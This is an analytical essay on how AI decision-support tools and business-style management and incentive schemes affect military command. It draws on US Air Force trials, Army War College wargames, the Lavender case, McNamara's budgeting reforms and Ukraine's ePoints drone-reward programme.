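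Lushenko presents the officers he surveyed as sceptics, and some of their comments support him. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." His earlier commentary, *Trust but verify* (2024), also reported that service members questioned the merits of teaming up with machines. But on average, the officers rated their trust in even fully autonomous systems above 3, the middle of the scale. They also trusted systems under full manual control less than those with shared control. They seem to be most comfortable when the machine does much of the work and a human keeps the final say. That is also the arrangement in which a commander can lose real authority while formally keeping it.

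The survey is limited evidence of how officers behave. An officer can believe that a human should make the final decision and still approve everything the software recommends. The survey also gave officers the number of civilians each system would kill. No headquarters has that number when a recommendation arrives, so officers who would refuse a system that kills hundreds of civilians may not realise they are using one.

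### The Air Force trials

The US Air Force has tested machine advice on tasks closer to staff work in trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software developers spend about two weeks alongside military battle managers, watch how they work and build tools for one step of the job. The Air Force then compares people working without the tools to either the tools alone or people using them.

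The task in the second trial, held in the summer of 2025, was to choose the best available weapon for an already identified target. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the tools produced recommendations in under ten seconds and matched human accuracy. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

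Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, who took part, was more restrained. In an interview for The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he estimated that the algorithm produced ten options in eight seconds, while the human crews produced three in 16 minutes. He added that not all of the machine's options would have worked. As an example of the kind of mistake, he described a weapon with an infrared sensor being proposed for a target under cloud. He thought people would have to check the options for the foreseeable future.

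That check is harder than it sounds. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 each. The official account mentions one tool whose recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time, before an adjustment that would have raised the figure above 90. If 70 per cent of 300 options were valid, 90 would be bad, and no officer could read all 300 in the time the software had saved. In practice the officer would look at the few the software ranked highest. The general's figure of ten options is more manageable, but it doesn't fit the official claim that machines generated 30 times as many options as people. The two figures may refer to different things.

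The third trial, in September 2025, produced the figures that advocates of these tools are most likely to quote. American, Canadian and British personnel planned whole courses of action, such as an airstrike or the relocation of aircraft from a damaged base. Henley reported for the Air Force in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes and 48 per cent of their options were viable. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options were viable.

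The colonel in charge, John Ohlund, heavily qualified this comparison in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, and people under pressure forgot material that the software retained. The company behind the 97 per cent had also cleaned up every spreadsheet and converted the written guidance into a form its tool could use. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

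The figures also compare the best of several tools with typical human performance, which favours the machines. A fairer test would include the best human crew, working on familiar problems. The organisers added the effects of weather by hand because the simulation couldn't fully include them, so the trial gives little evidence about whether the tools had stopped proposing infrared weapons for cloudy days.

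The result still matters, because wars also produce unfamiliar problems, tired people and too many documents, and a tool that takes all 20 pages into account would be valuable. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, said that some of the machine's plans were about 80 per cent of a solution and gave the crew something to build on, which is a good way to use the advice. But the Air Force's published accounts report the speed and quality of plans, not how often a crew accepted a bad one. Nguyen came to trust the tools because they were useful, but nobody in the trial was trying to mislead her.

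Planning a course of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of a battle decision, and the service has started to combine tools that handle different steps. A 2026 trial called MASH joined software from the first three DASH events (U.S. Space Force, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reported faster decisions and better teamwork between people and machines. A further DASH trial put a Space Force officer in charge of a joint crew. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) quotes the trial's leaders as saying that well-designed tools can free up an operator's attention.

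Errors accumulate when the steps are joined together. If software handled all 13 steps, each step was valid 97 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, the whole chain would be right only about 67 per cent of the time (0.97 to the power of 13). People checking between steps would catch some errors, but those checks also slow the process down.

### When the machine answers first

Experiments at the US Army War College examined more closely how a group reasons when it can use AI. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame held on 18 July 2025 with people training for the staff of a theatre army, the headquarters for Army forces across a region. One team could use Donovan, the planning platform, running OpenAI's GPT-4o. Earlier experiments had made the organisers wary, so they discouraged the team from using it at the start.

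As soon as the rules allowed, the team asked Donovan for a plan. Donovan's plan looked sound but ignored resource limits, and the players built on it for thirty minutes before they noticed the flaw. Even then, one player defended it by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say the delay nearly made the team lose the game. They call the problem anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one hears.

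In an exercise on 1 July, by contrast, Army strategists on their basic course didn't simply defer to the machine. They had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack, and they settled on a policy far less aggressive than the machine's first suggestion. The scenario hadn't mentioned Taiwan, and neither did the strategists or the machine, though the lead facilitator thought any answer should have considered it.

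Wilcox and Metcalf take this as evidence that language models can't reason about something outside their data. That seems too strong, because the students also missed Taiwan until a facilitator pointed it out. The exercise is better evidence that a group can reject a machine's proposals and still not notice what they leave out. The aircraft experiment couldn't test for this, because it measured only whether people followed advice they had received. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about omissions, such as a radar that the software has filtered out.

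The machine's aggressive suggestion fits earlier research. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to national security experts and, separately, to language models playing the same roles. The experts and models broadly agreed but differed significantly in the individual actions they chose, and the models' willingness to use force depended partly on the model. The study didn't test what experts do when a machine advises them, which the War College exercises begin to show.

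Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. They report two games, without a count of teams or a comparison group. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, and a newer one might well have detected the shortage of resources.

### Seconds to decide

In the best-known wartime case, Israel's campaign in Gaza, Israeli forces used two systems, Lavender and Habsora (Hebrew for "the Gospel"), to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants. Early reports claimed that Lavender produced potential targets and that reviewers had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation by Elizabeth Dwoskin, think this was probably incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that human commanders had chosen to accept under Israel's rules of engagement.

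The two accounts differ on whether commanders made the decision. If reviewers had only seconds per target, they were rubber-stamping, and the software was in effect choosing whom to strike. If commanders knowingly set a low standard of confidence, they were exercising command, and the software carried out their choice. The second account makes commanders more clearly responsible for the mistakes that followed. The accounts could both be true, because a commander who accepts a lower standard gets a longer list of targets, and unless someone adds reviewers, each target gets less review time.

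To decide between them, an investigator would need to know who could change the standard, what evidence the reviewers looked at and how many recommendations they rejected. Kahn and colleagues cite press reports that Maven brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days during the war against Iran, but the faster delivery leaves the same questions open.

People have also died because officers distrusted a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own mistaken judgement. A rule that officers must always prefer their own judgement would not have prevented the shootdown.

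### When people defer and when they resist

These cases differ in whether people formed their own answer before seeing the machine's. Participants in the aircraft experiment had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, and most of them kept it. The War College team consulted the machine before making its own plan, and then had trouble abandoning the machine's plan. None of these studies directly compared the two sequences with serving officers, so it is an inference that the sequence explains the difference, but it agrees with Wilcox and Metcalf's recommendation that planners think a problem through before they run it by the software. A targeting system that opens with a ranked list shows officers the machine's answer before they have formed their own.

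A tool's good record also encourages people to defer to it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This can cancel much of the benefit of better software. As an invented example, suppose that a tool is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and an alert officer catches four out of five errors, so errors get through in 2 per cent of cases. If a new version is wrong in only 2 per cent of cases, but the officer has relaxed and catches one error in five, errors still get through in 1.6 per cent of cases.

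People probably resist a machine's advice more when its mistakes could hurt them. In tests by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. A staff officer choosing a target a hundred kilometres away does not have that reason to resist. One pilot is weak evidence, but his case is a reason not to assume that staff officers will share this distrust.

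Training may help people use advice without obeying it. Before a staff-college wargame described in Small Wars Journal (2026), students spent two hours learning to write precise prompts and to override the machine. But Kahn and colleagues warn that correcting one fault doesn't necessarily correct the other. Lushenko also cites research in which a person and a machine together did worse than the more capable of the two would have done alone.

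None of these studies rewarded people for following the advice. A unit that earns points for each confirmed hit would have a further reason to accept a target that appears on its screen and not spend ten minutes looking for evidence against it. No one knows how strong that effect would be.

### Habits over several years

The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, the War College players had a single game, and the Air Force crews worked with their tools for a fortnight at most. Command habits take much longer to form, and presumably to fade. Wilcox and Metcalf fear that officers who routinely leave their thinking to machines will lose judgement that can take a career to build. Lushenko points to research suggesting an opposite risk for the software's advocates, that people start with high trust in AI and lose it as they see it make mistakes. Both could happen, if officers lose the ability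 to work without a tool and then lose confidence in it.

To settle this, a study would have to follow the same headquarters for several years. Every few months, its staff would plan an operation with the software switched off, and outside judges would compare the results with earlier ones. The researchers would also record how often the commander asked for an option that wasn't on the list. They would need to track newcomers separately, because officers who had never planned without the software would show no decline, even if the headquarters had come to depend on it.

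## How civilian management methods entered the armed forces

Governments brought civilian methods into military decisions long before AI. From the 1960s they copied techniques that companies used to plan, measure and motivate, and used each one to decide something that officers had previously decided by judgement. Few of these methods altered the authority to give orders in battle, but they changed what forces bought, who was promoted and what counted as success, and these changes affected how officers commanded.

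### McNamara's budget

Until 1961 the US Army, Navy and Air Force each drew up its own budget, and the Secretary of Defense did little more than set a spending ceiling. The three services would have to fight together, but nobody systematically compared what they were buying. General Maxwell Taylor, a former Army chief of staff, told Congress in 1960 that "we do not know what kind and how much defense we are buying" (quoted in Hodgson, *Deciding to Buy*, 2010).

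Robert McNamara became Secretary of Defense in 1961 after a career at the Ford Motor Company. According to the defence website War on the Rocks, he installed a system similar to the one he had used there, called the Planning, Programming and Budgeting System (PPBS). Planners first set out what the country needed its forces to do. Programmers then grouped weapons by purpose, whichever service owned them, and compared what each option would cost and achieve over several years. For example, Air Force bombers now competed with the Navy's missile submarines as "strategic forces". Finally, the department turned its choices into next year's budget. Hammond (1968), in *A Functional Analysis of Defense Department Decision-Making in the McNamara Administration*, called this a major management revolution, although few of the techniques were new. Their effect came from combining them in one system.

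The method soon clashed with naval judgement over nuclear-powered surface ships. McNamara's analysts estimated that a conventional aircraft carrier could sail 8,000 miles at 20 knots without refuelling, and a nuclear one 475,000. They conceded that this gave the Navy considerably more tactical flexibility. But carriers also have to take on food, ammunition and aviation fuel, and under Cold War conditions a conventional carrier ran short of these at about the same time as its own fuel. A nuclear carrier's escorts would also need reactors to keep up. Nuclear power for three carriers and nine frigates would add $642 million to the five-year programme, enough to buy and run either two more conventional carriers or seven guided-missile frigates for 20 years. The analysts therefore recommended no more than one nuclear carrier group for the time being.

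This calculation depends heavily on the assumption of "Cold War conditions". A carrier racing to an unexpected war might use its supplies differently. An admiral who said that extra range would be valuable in situations nobody could list might well have been right, but the method had no way to estimate that value. McNamara found the Navy's analysis of flexibility unsatisfactory, so the admirals now had to prove their case. He chose conventional engines for the next carrier, the *John F. Kennedy*, and later accepted nuclear power for the *Nimitz*, which needed only two reactors compared with eight on the first nuclear carrier.

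Many officers resented having to argue on these terms. General Thomas White, a former Air Force chief of staff, complained in 1963 about the "pipe-smoking, tree-full-of-owls type" of defence intellectual and doubted that such people could stand up to the enemy. Alain Enthoven, who ran McNamara's weapons analysis, held that nobody should treat any analysis as universally correct, because all analysis relies on assumptions that others can challenge. The Navy's figures support him to some extent. In 1962 the Navy told Congress that modernising the fleet would take 366 new ships, but later analysis found that 68 of the old ships it planned to replace could serve into the mid-1970s.

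McNamara's system moved decisions from the service chiefs to their civilian superior, the Secretary of Defense, who was still a person and still answered to the President. A 1958 law had already given the Secretary control over how money was divided among the services. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he had formal authority but little real authority, because the services held the information. McNamara's analysts gave him real authority. In this case, better analysis strengthened the person at the top, which is also what the makers of decision-support software promise.

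Gorham's *PPBS* (1967) described a popular belief that "cost-benefiters" with computers were taking over decisions across the federal government. But the services soon regained part of their power. Under McNamara's successors, they drew up their own programmes again and the Secretary's analysts reviewed them, according to Acquisition Talk's *How McNamara’s top-down structure was flipped, but equally insidious forces prevailed* (2020).

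### Officers as managers

The sociologist Morris Janowitz described a related change among officers in *The Professional Soldier* (1960). He distinguished the heroic leader, who embodies the fighting spirit, the military manager, who applies rational methods to war, and the military technologist, who supplies specialist skill. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Military Profession, Professional Mastery and Military Thinking* quotes his view that armed forces need a balance of the three, which varies at each level of the hierarchy. Janowitz also thought that military authority was shifting from domination towards persuasion. A commander can order a rifleman forward but has to explain and negotiate when relying on an engineer's knowledge.

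Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military Mission* attributes part of the change to nuclear deterrence. Once the main task was to prevent a war, military leaders had to consider politics and economics, and they began to think more like civilians. An officer complained in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Chore or Challenge* (1964) that cost studies and economic analysis had blurred the line between managers and the leaders who command men in combat.

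According to the sociologist Charles Moskos, civilian methods affected why soldiers served. The United States ended conscription in 1973 and had to compete with civilian employers for volunteers. In *The All-Volunteer Military*, Moskos (1977) asked whether service was still a calling or had become an occupation. In his account, members of an institution follow a calling for a higher good, take on duties beyond their speciality, and are paid mainly by rank and seniority. In an occupation, supply and demand set the pay, so a scarce technician can earn more than an infantryman of the same rank, and people do only the job in their contract.

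If Moskos was right, a points scheme would seem less strange to today's soldiers than to their grandfathers, because the armed forces already use money to influence who joins and who stays. But a recruitment bonus only persuades someone to join. After that, the person has to follow orders, and the bonus doesn't determine what a unit attacks. *The Retransformation of Soldiers’ Identities*, an essay on Moskos's model, reports the criticism that "institution" describes an entire organisation while "occupation" describes how individuals relate to their work. The two can therefore coexist, and a sergeant who enlisted for the money may still risk his life for his friends. Moskos himself said in an interview published by the military news service DVIDS that the armed forces can't operate like a civilian organisation because their members may have to give their lives.

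In *Crisis in Command* (1978), Richard Gabriel and Paul Savage made the harsher charge that officers in Vietnam had come to behave like ambitious executives, and that this wrecked the Army's cohesion. Soldiers served for a year, but officers typically commanded a unit for only about six months, because many needed a command on their record to win promotion. An officer often left just as he was learning the job, and superiors judged him by figures he could deliver in that time, such as body counts. Gabriel and Savage cited desertion, drug use, refusals to fight and soldiers' attacks on their own officers as the consequences.

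Their evidence doesn't separate careerism from other possible causes of the indiscipline. Much of it came late, when the public had turned against the war and the Army was withdrawing, but short command tours had been normal from early on. Drug use and racial conflict were also rising in American cities. The narrower claim that the career system distorted command has better support. In 1970 Walter Ulmer and Mike Malone studied the officer corps for the Army War College, and the officers they consulted described a familiar type of commander who was in the job briefly, feared failure and sent up optimistic reports. The promotion system rewarded these commanders for exaggerating, though nobody had ordered them to, so an incentive was already influencing behaviour in a force that officially ran on orders.

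### Why mission command suffered

In a 2010 study of the US Army's attempt to adopt mission command, Eitan Shamir, a scholar of military command, found that the Army had put it into doctrine but had been less successful at using it in operations. He blamed a managerial approach to command with roots in Frederick Taylor's scientific management, Henry Ford's factories and, later, systems analysis. In Taylor's scheme, experts work out the best way to do a job and workers follow it, whereas mission command assumes that the person closest to the work often knows best how to do it.

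*Mission Command-able* (Stephenson, 2016) describes the effect on careers. Officers imitated businesspeople, and success came to mean holding a small set of "career enhancing" posts. In the 1990s this produced a "zero-defect army", in which one failure on a quantitative measure could end an officer's advancement. Fear of casualties grew so strong that American soldiers in the Balkans had to wear body armour even on base and off duty.

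Initiative would suffer if one failure could end a commander's career. Suppose a battalion commander makes 20 decisions a year on her own initiative, and each has a 5 per cent chance of going visibly wrong (the numbers are invented). Her chance of a clean record is about 36 per cent after one year and 13 per cent after two, so she would be wise to ask permission first. Her superior, whose record depends partly on hers, has a reason to give detailed instructions. Authority therefore moves upwards, even though under the doctrine both of them should delegate it.

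Stephenson dates the Army's adoption of corporate practices to the years after Vietnam. That is probably too late, since Shamir traces the managerial approach to much older ideas and Gabriel and Savage saw its effects during the war. Stephenson relies on published histories of the Army's culture, which he compares with its doctrine. He also lists other habits that get in the way of mission command, including a preference for technology and massed firepower, so management is not the only obstacle. Still, The Strategy Bridge's *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* (2019) used Shamir's framework and likewise found that institutional pressures were changing mission command in practice, and that the Army had no formal way to deal with them.

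### The case for management

Defenders of management start from the fact that a commander can only fire a shell that somebody ordered, paid for and shipped, often years before. They can also point to the size of the budget. In the Department of War's *Honorable Jay Hurst and Lt. Gen. Steven Whitney Hold Press Briefing* on the 2027 budget, officials presented a request for $1.5 trillion, including more than $750 billion to develop and buy weapons. No general has enough experience to divide that money among submarines, satellites and barracks by instinct.

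The record before McNamara supports the case for his methods. Brookings' *Financing the Fight* (2021) notes that the Pentagon had a comptroller and a more rational budget by the end of the 1950s, but that the services' spending was still not closely tied to defence plans. *PPBS to PPBE* quotes McNamara's argument that one can't simply ask whether something "might be nice to have", and that someone has to judge how much is enough. On this view, management leaves judgement to people but makes them set out their reasons where others can check them.

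Even the system's reformers want to keep much of it. Congress set up a commission to review the process, now called PPBE, and the commission's staff conducted more than 400 interviews. The Commission on PPBE Reform's *Final Report* (2024) credits the process with considering many views and making leaders plan for costs several years ahead. It nevertheless recommends a replacement, mainly because the process reacts too slowly to new threats and technology. It also criticises a rule under which operating funds expire if the department doesn't commit them within the year, which can lead to rushed year-end spending on low priorities. The commission wants to improve management rather than reduce it, and its proposed replacement would use more analysis at the start.

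Current practice may be moving away from McNamara's methods. Five-year spending projections were one of his main tools, but Defense Daily's *Official* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the acting comptroller would not commit to including one with the coming budget request.

The defenders are right about budgets and supply, where a command can't work without management. Their case is weaker for decisions in combat. Someone choosing between two kinds of frigate has months to compare known options with estimated costs, while a brigade commander deciding at night whether to keep hunting a radar or help the infantry has only minutes. The commander also faces an enemy who is trying to make the estimates wrong.

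### Targets and contracts at a defence ministry

From the 1980s, governments went beyond planning and began to run public services more like businesses. The political scientist Christopher Hood named this approach New Public Management in 1991. Under this approach, a minister can set an office a numerical target, sign a contract with an outside supplier, tie managers' pay to results, or create an internal market in which one public body charges another for its services. In each case, the superior specifies the result and gives fewer instructions about how to do the work.

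The British Ministry of Defence adopted several of these tools. In 2001, for example, it required its aircraft repair agency to cover its costs from the prices it charged, mostly to the armed forces. The ministry's new logistics organisation had set out to cut its costs by a fifth in five years, and relied heavily on contractors.

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), a government inquiry led by the senior lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most likely leaked onto a hot pipe. The dangerous design was decades old, so management reforms hadn't created it. But the Ministry of Defence had recently paid for a formal safety review that should have caught it. BAE Systems, the contractor, left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and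 another 30 per cent unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work anyway, and the ministry accepted it.

Haddon-Cave found that business and financial targets had displaced airworthiness as the ministry's priority. The ministry could count savings every year, whereas neglect of airworthiness may not show up in any figure until an aircraft crashes. The contract had a similar weakness, because a manager can easily confirm that a supplier has delivered a safety document but needs an engineer's judgement to tell whether it's any good. The reforms had left fewer senior people whose main job was to exercise that judgement. This is one case, and an inquiry into a disaster will look for failures, but it illustrates how a target can replace professional judgement without anyone ordering officers to ignore safety.

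### Management by software

In algorithmic management, software assigns, rates, rewards and disciplines workers in place of a supervisor. Katherine Kellogg, Melissa Valentine and Angèle Christin reviewed research on it in *Algorithms at Work* (2020). They found that employers use algorithms to direct workers by restricting and recommending, to evaluate them by recording and rating, and to discipline them by replacing and rewarding.

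Ride-hailing combines all six. Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark described how it worked for American Uber drivers in *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (2016). When a passenger requested a ride, the software chose a nearby driver and offered the trip. The driver had about 15 seconds to accept, usually without seeing the destination. If the driver declined, the software offered the trip to someone else. Between trips, a map showed where high demand had raised fares. The phone recorded the journey, the passenger gave the driver up to five stars, and a driver whose average fell below roughly 4.6 risked losing access to the app. No human supervisor told the driver what to do at any point. Uber has since started showing many drivers the fare and destination in advance.

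A military unit could copy some of these functions more easily than others. Kellogg and colleagues wrote about civilian work, so the comparison below is an inference.

| Function | Ride-hailing | Possible military version | Does it depend on freedom to leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting | Hides the destination until the driver accepts | Shows a crew only some of the targets | No |
| Recommending | Shows where fares are high | Ranks targets for a crew | No |
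| Recording | Logs each trip by phone | Logs each strike on video | No |
| Rating | Averages passengers' stars | Scores confirmed results | No, but there is no customer to do the rating |
| Replacing | Blocks low-rated drivers | Takes missions away from low-scoring units | Largely |
| Rewarding | Raises fares to bring out more drivers | Gives points for chosen targets | Partly |

A threat to replace people works when they want to stay and others are waiting to take the job. A conscript might be relieved to be removed from the front, and an army can't dismiss a brigade that is holding a sector. It can dismiss the brigade's commander, but armies had that power long before apps existed.

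Rewards also depend on people's freedom to accept or refuse work. When fares rise, drivers who were at home come out to work, so the total supply of rides increases. An army has few idle crews, so if it triples the points for radars, most of the additional radar hunters will come from other tasks, such as protecting infantry. When drivers turn down a trip, the company learns that the fare is too low for the trouble involved and can raise it. A soldier who has to go anyway provides no such signal, so the points for a dangerous target could remain far too low.

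Soldiers also lack the driver's main protection against a bad system, which is being able to log off the app or work for a competitor. They can only complain to a superior, so it is more important that the superior has the power to change the system.

Decision-support software, like management software, restricts and recommends. The same platform could manage a drone crew and narrow the choices of the officer above it, without anyone calling the second use management. The Pentagon has compared its plans for joint command to ride-hailing, but it was referring to matching sensors to weapons, not to the ratings and bonuses used to manage drivers.

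### Business methods and the warrior ethos

The US military is now bringing in business people as well as business methods. In June 2025 the US Army created Detachment 201, a reserve unit for technology executives, and commissioned its first four members directly as lieutenant colonels: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief. They advise the Army part-time. Their rank gives them access, but they do not lead troops. Critics worried about conflicts of interest, and Palantir does supply the Maven targeting platform.

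The department published a new AI strategy in January 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026) summarises an article by Annett and Giordano, who say the strategy makes AI central to national power. They also report that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wants the whole workforce to adopt AI rapidly, for both efficiency and fighting. Pursuing both aims in one programme makes it harder to confine management software to office work.

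The department openly prefers business methods in purchasing. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced in May 2026 that it had moved "from bureaucracy to business" and replaced officials with private-sector negotiators whom he called "Deal Team Six". In September his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered a shift towards commercial accounting rules. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Moves to Shift Contractor Accounting to Commercial Standards*, Feinberg's plan would also base contractors' profits on the value they deliver and the risk they carry, rather than on cost alone.

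Hegseth is also leading the opposite push, to restore a "warrior ethos" and commanders' authority. In September 2025 he told several hundred generals and admirals that he would overhaul the procedures for complaints and inspections, because leaders had been walking on eggshells. He also said that honest mistakes shouldn't follow people throughout their careers, which is close to Stephenson's criticism of the zero-defect army. Supporters see no conflict between the two campaigns. *Pete Hegseth Announces That the Department of War Is Cracking Down* (2026), a report by the conservative outlet Townhall on the move to business methods, ends with an editor's note celebrating the return of the warrior ethos.

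The two reforms can coexist as long as business methods govern purchasing and warriors run the units. It isn't clear how long either will last, since AEI's *Durable Defense* (2026) finds that the Pentagon's institutional incentives favour continuity and avoiding risk. Software such as Maven falls on both sides of this division, since it is a commercial product that officers use in combat. Fewer inspections and complaints may make a brigade commander bolder, but they don't give her more control over which targets the software shows her.

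## Ukraine's points system: rewards in place of some orders

Ukraine has taken business methods further into combat than the Pentagon has. Under its Army of Drones Bonus programme, also known as ePoints, a unit earns points by proving that it has killed a Russian soldier, destroyed a vehicle or completed another task on an official list. It can spend the points on drones and other equipment in an online shop, Brave1 Market. "The more you destroy, the more you receive," Andrii Hrytseniuk says in The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game*. He heads Brave1, the government agency behind the programme.

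The Ministry of Digital Transformation started ePoints as a pilot in August 2024 under Mykhailo Fedorov, who has since become defence minister. Drones were scarce at the front, and some units got more than two-thirds of theirs from donations. *How Ukraine Turned a Point-Based Rewards System Into an Effective Model*, an article by Kabachynskyi for a government-run outlet, reports that the old practice of dividing drones evenly could not keep up with demand. ePoints sends more drones to units that can show results. Shuster (2025) reports in *WAR GAMES* that American military officials have taken an interest in the system.

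### From a hit to a new drone

Suppose a crew destroys a tank with an FPV drone, a small explosive aircraft that the pilot steers through its camera. The camera goes dead on impact, so it can't show what happened to the tank, and a second drone has to film the wreck. The unit then uploads both videos to Delta, the system that Ukrainian forces use to share information about the battlefield. A commander with the call sign Prickly told the journalist Tamar Jacoby that his unit sends in a montage every day. He said that getting the proof often takes a second sortie and sometimes a third or fourth. (Jacoby wrote for Forbes, and her article is also available as BitcoinEthereumNews' *Kyiv’s E-Points Drone Marketplace*.)

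Analysts in Kyiv check each claim. They examine thousands of hits a day and classify each as "hit" or "destroyed", according to BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*. At the time of that report, a damaged tank earned 20 points and a destroyed one 40. The analysts find artillery hardest to judge because Russian crews dig in their guns and hide them. A state communications agency did the checking until August 2025, when the government relaunched the programme and Brave1 took over, according to hi-tech.ua's *Ukrainian military will be able to exchange hitting targets points for drones* (2025).

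The points go into the unit's account on Brave1 Market. In the spring of 2025 a Vampire heavy bomber drone cost 43 points, according to Khomenko in *Ukraine Launches Point-Based Rewards for Drone Operators*, so destroying one tank earned almost enough points to buy a Vampire. Someone authorised by the unit logs in and chooses from the catalogue. The order then passes automatically to DOT-Chain Defence, a system in which the Defence Ministry's procurement agency signs the contract and pays the manufacturer (dev.ua's *e-points 2.0* sets out these rules). The manufacturer delivers directly to the unit, in 10 days on average, according to the Ministry of Defence's *How the military can obtain equipment through DOT-Chain Defence*.

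| Step | What people do | What software does |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | Commanders and crews choose the target and attack it | Carries the video from the drone |
| Proof | A second crew films the result, and the unit uploads the clips | Delta stores them |
| Verification | Analysts decide what the unit hit and whether they can confirm it | Delta holds the record |
| Points | Officials decide in advance what each target is worth | Brave1 Market shows the balance |
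| Ranking | The ministry publishes a table of units | Supplies the totals |
| Purchase | The unit's buyer chooses the equipment | Brave1 Market passes the order on |
| Delivery | The agency pays, the manufacturer delivers and the unit's commander signs | DOT-Chain Defence tracks the order and produces the documents |

ePoints is therefore only partly an automated incentive system. Software stores the proof, keeps the accounts and moves the orders, but people decide what to attack, whether the attack worked and how much it was worth. Some of this could change. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026) reports that Ukraine trains AI models on the verified strikes and plans to improve its video verification. A program that could recognise a destroyed gun might replace some of the analysts in Kyiv, though this alone wouldn't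 give software any say over what a gun is worth.

On 5 August 2026, the Defence Ministry said that units had ordered $1 billion of equipment in the market's first year (Laichter, 2026, *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*). Manufacturers had delivered around 500,000 drones, ground robots and electronic devices to more than 400 units. If the deliveries were worth about as much as the orders, the average item cost about $2,000.

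The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine expands 'ePoints' system that rewards battlefield kills with weapons credits* (2026) wrongly converts 14 billion hryvnias, the value of orders in the first months of 2026, into "around $319,000". The correct figure is about $319 million. Manufacturers had delivered 181,000 items in that period, which at $319,000 would have cost less than two dollars each.

Even at this size, ePoints only supplements the equipment that the state distributes centrally. *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified* (Shevko, 2025) reported in June 2025, before the relaunch, that many units got only 20 per cent of their drones from the programme. A unit that earned no points would have lost a useful source of supply but still had drones.

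### The changing price of a target

Officials have repeatedly revised the rewards as the fighting has changed. The Defence Ministry keeps the points table classified, so the values below come from official announcements and from what soldiers and officials have told reporters.

| When | Change |
|---|---|
| Early in the programme | 2 or 3 points for killing an infantryman, 40 for destroying a tank |
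| By April 2025 | 6 points for an infantryman |
| June or September 2025 | 12 points for an infantryman |
| September 2025 | Points for deliveries by ground robot |
| March 2026 | Points for snipers, army aviation and mobile air-defence crews, and an "innovation multiplier" |
| April 2026 | Twice as many points for a drone operator as for an infantryman |
| 4 December 2026 | Five times as many points for a jet-powered attack drone as for a propeller-driven one |

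Sources disagree about when the reward for infantry reached 12 points. Shevko's article of 8 June 2025 gives that figure, as does a Business Insider report by Matthew Loh that Low (2025) reposted. But Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program* (2025), a government page, says the reward doubled in September, and Laichter gives the same date. The September change is unlikely to have been from 12 to 24, because a Telegraph report that Low (2026) reposted still put the reward at 12 in January 2026. Brave1 also told the BBC that a kill earned 6 points at about the time of the August relaunch, after Shevko had already reported 12. Officials may have announced or tried out the higher reward in June and applied it to everyone in September, but none of the sources confirms this.

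The reward for tanks is also uncertain. Loh reported that it fell from 40 points to 8 in mid-2025 because Ukraine had already destroyed so many tanks. But Vision IAS's *Ukraine gamifies the war* (2025) listed it as 40 in November, and the Telegraph did the same in January 2026. Some of these reports may have repeated an old table.

The April 2026 announcement about drone operators may not have changed much either. UNN's *Ministry of Defense doubles "bonuses" for destroying enemy drone operators* presents the doubled bonus as new, but almost a year earlier Loh had reported 25 points for killing an operator and 12 for killing an infantryman. The announcement did clearly change the rules for reconnaissance. The ministry removed the limit on how far from the front crews could earn points for finding a Russian drone team.

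Unlike the other rewards, the innovation multiplier gives extra points for new ways of using unmanned systems. According to *Updated e-Points system*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence introduced it to find effective tactics and spread them faster. Someone has to judge whether a tactic is new, so this reward probably depends more on an official's opinion than a count of tanks does.

The December 2026 change raised the reward to encourage short-range air-defence units to use new weapons. Ukraine had mostly relied on aircraft to shoot down Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5 drones, but it had begun to field fast interceptor drones and automatic gun turrets that could do so from the ground. The ministry acknowledged that, besides new weapons, units needed better tactics for using them and proper supplies, according to Novynarnia's *За збиття реактивних дронів військовим нараховуватимуть уп'ятеро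 більше бойових балів* (2026).

### What a crew would choose

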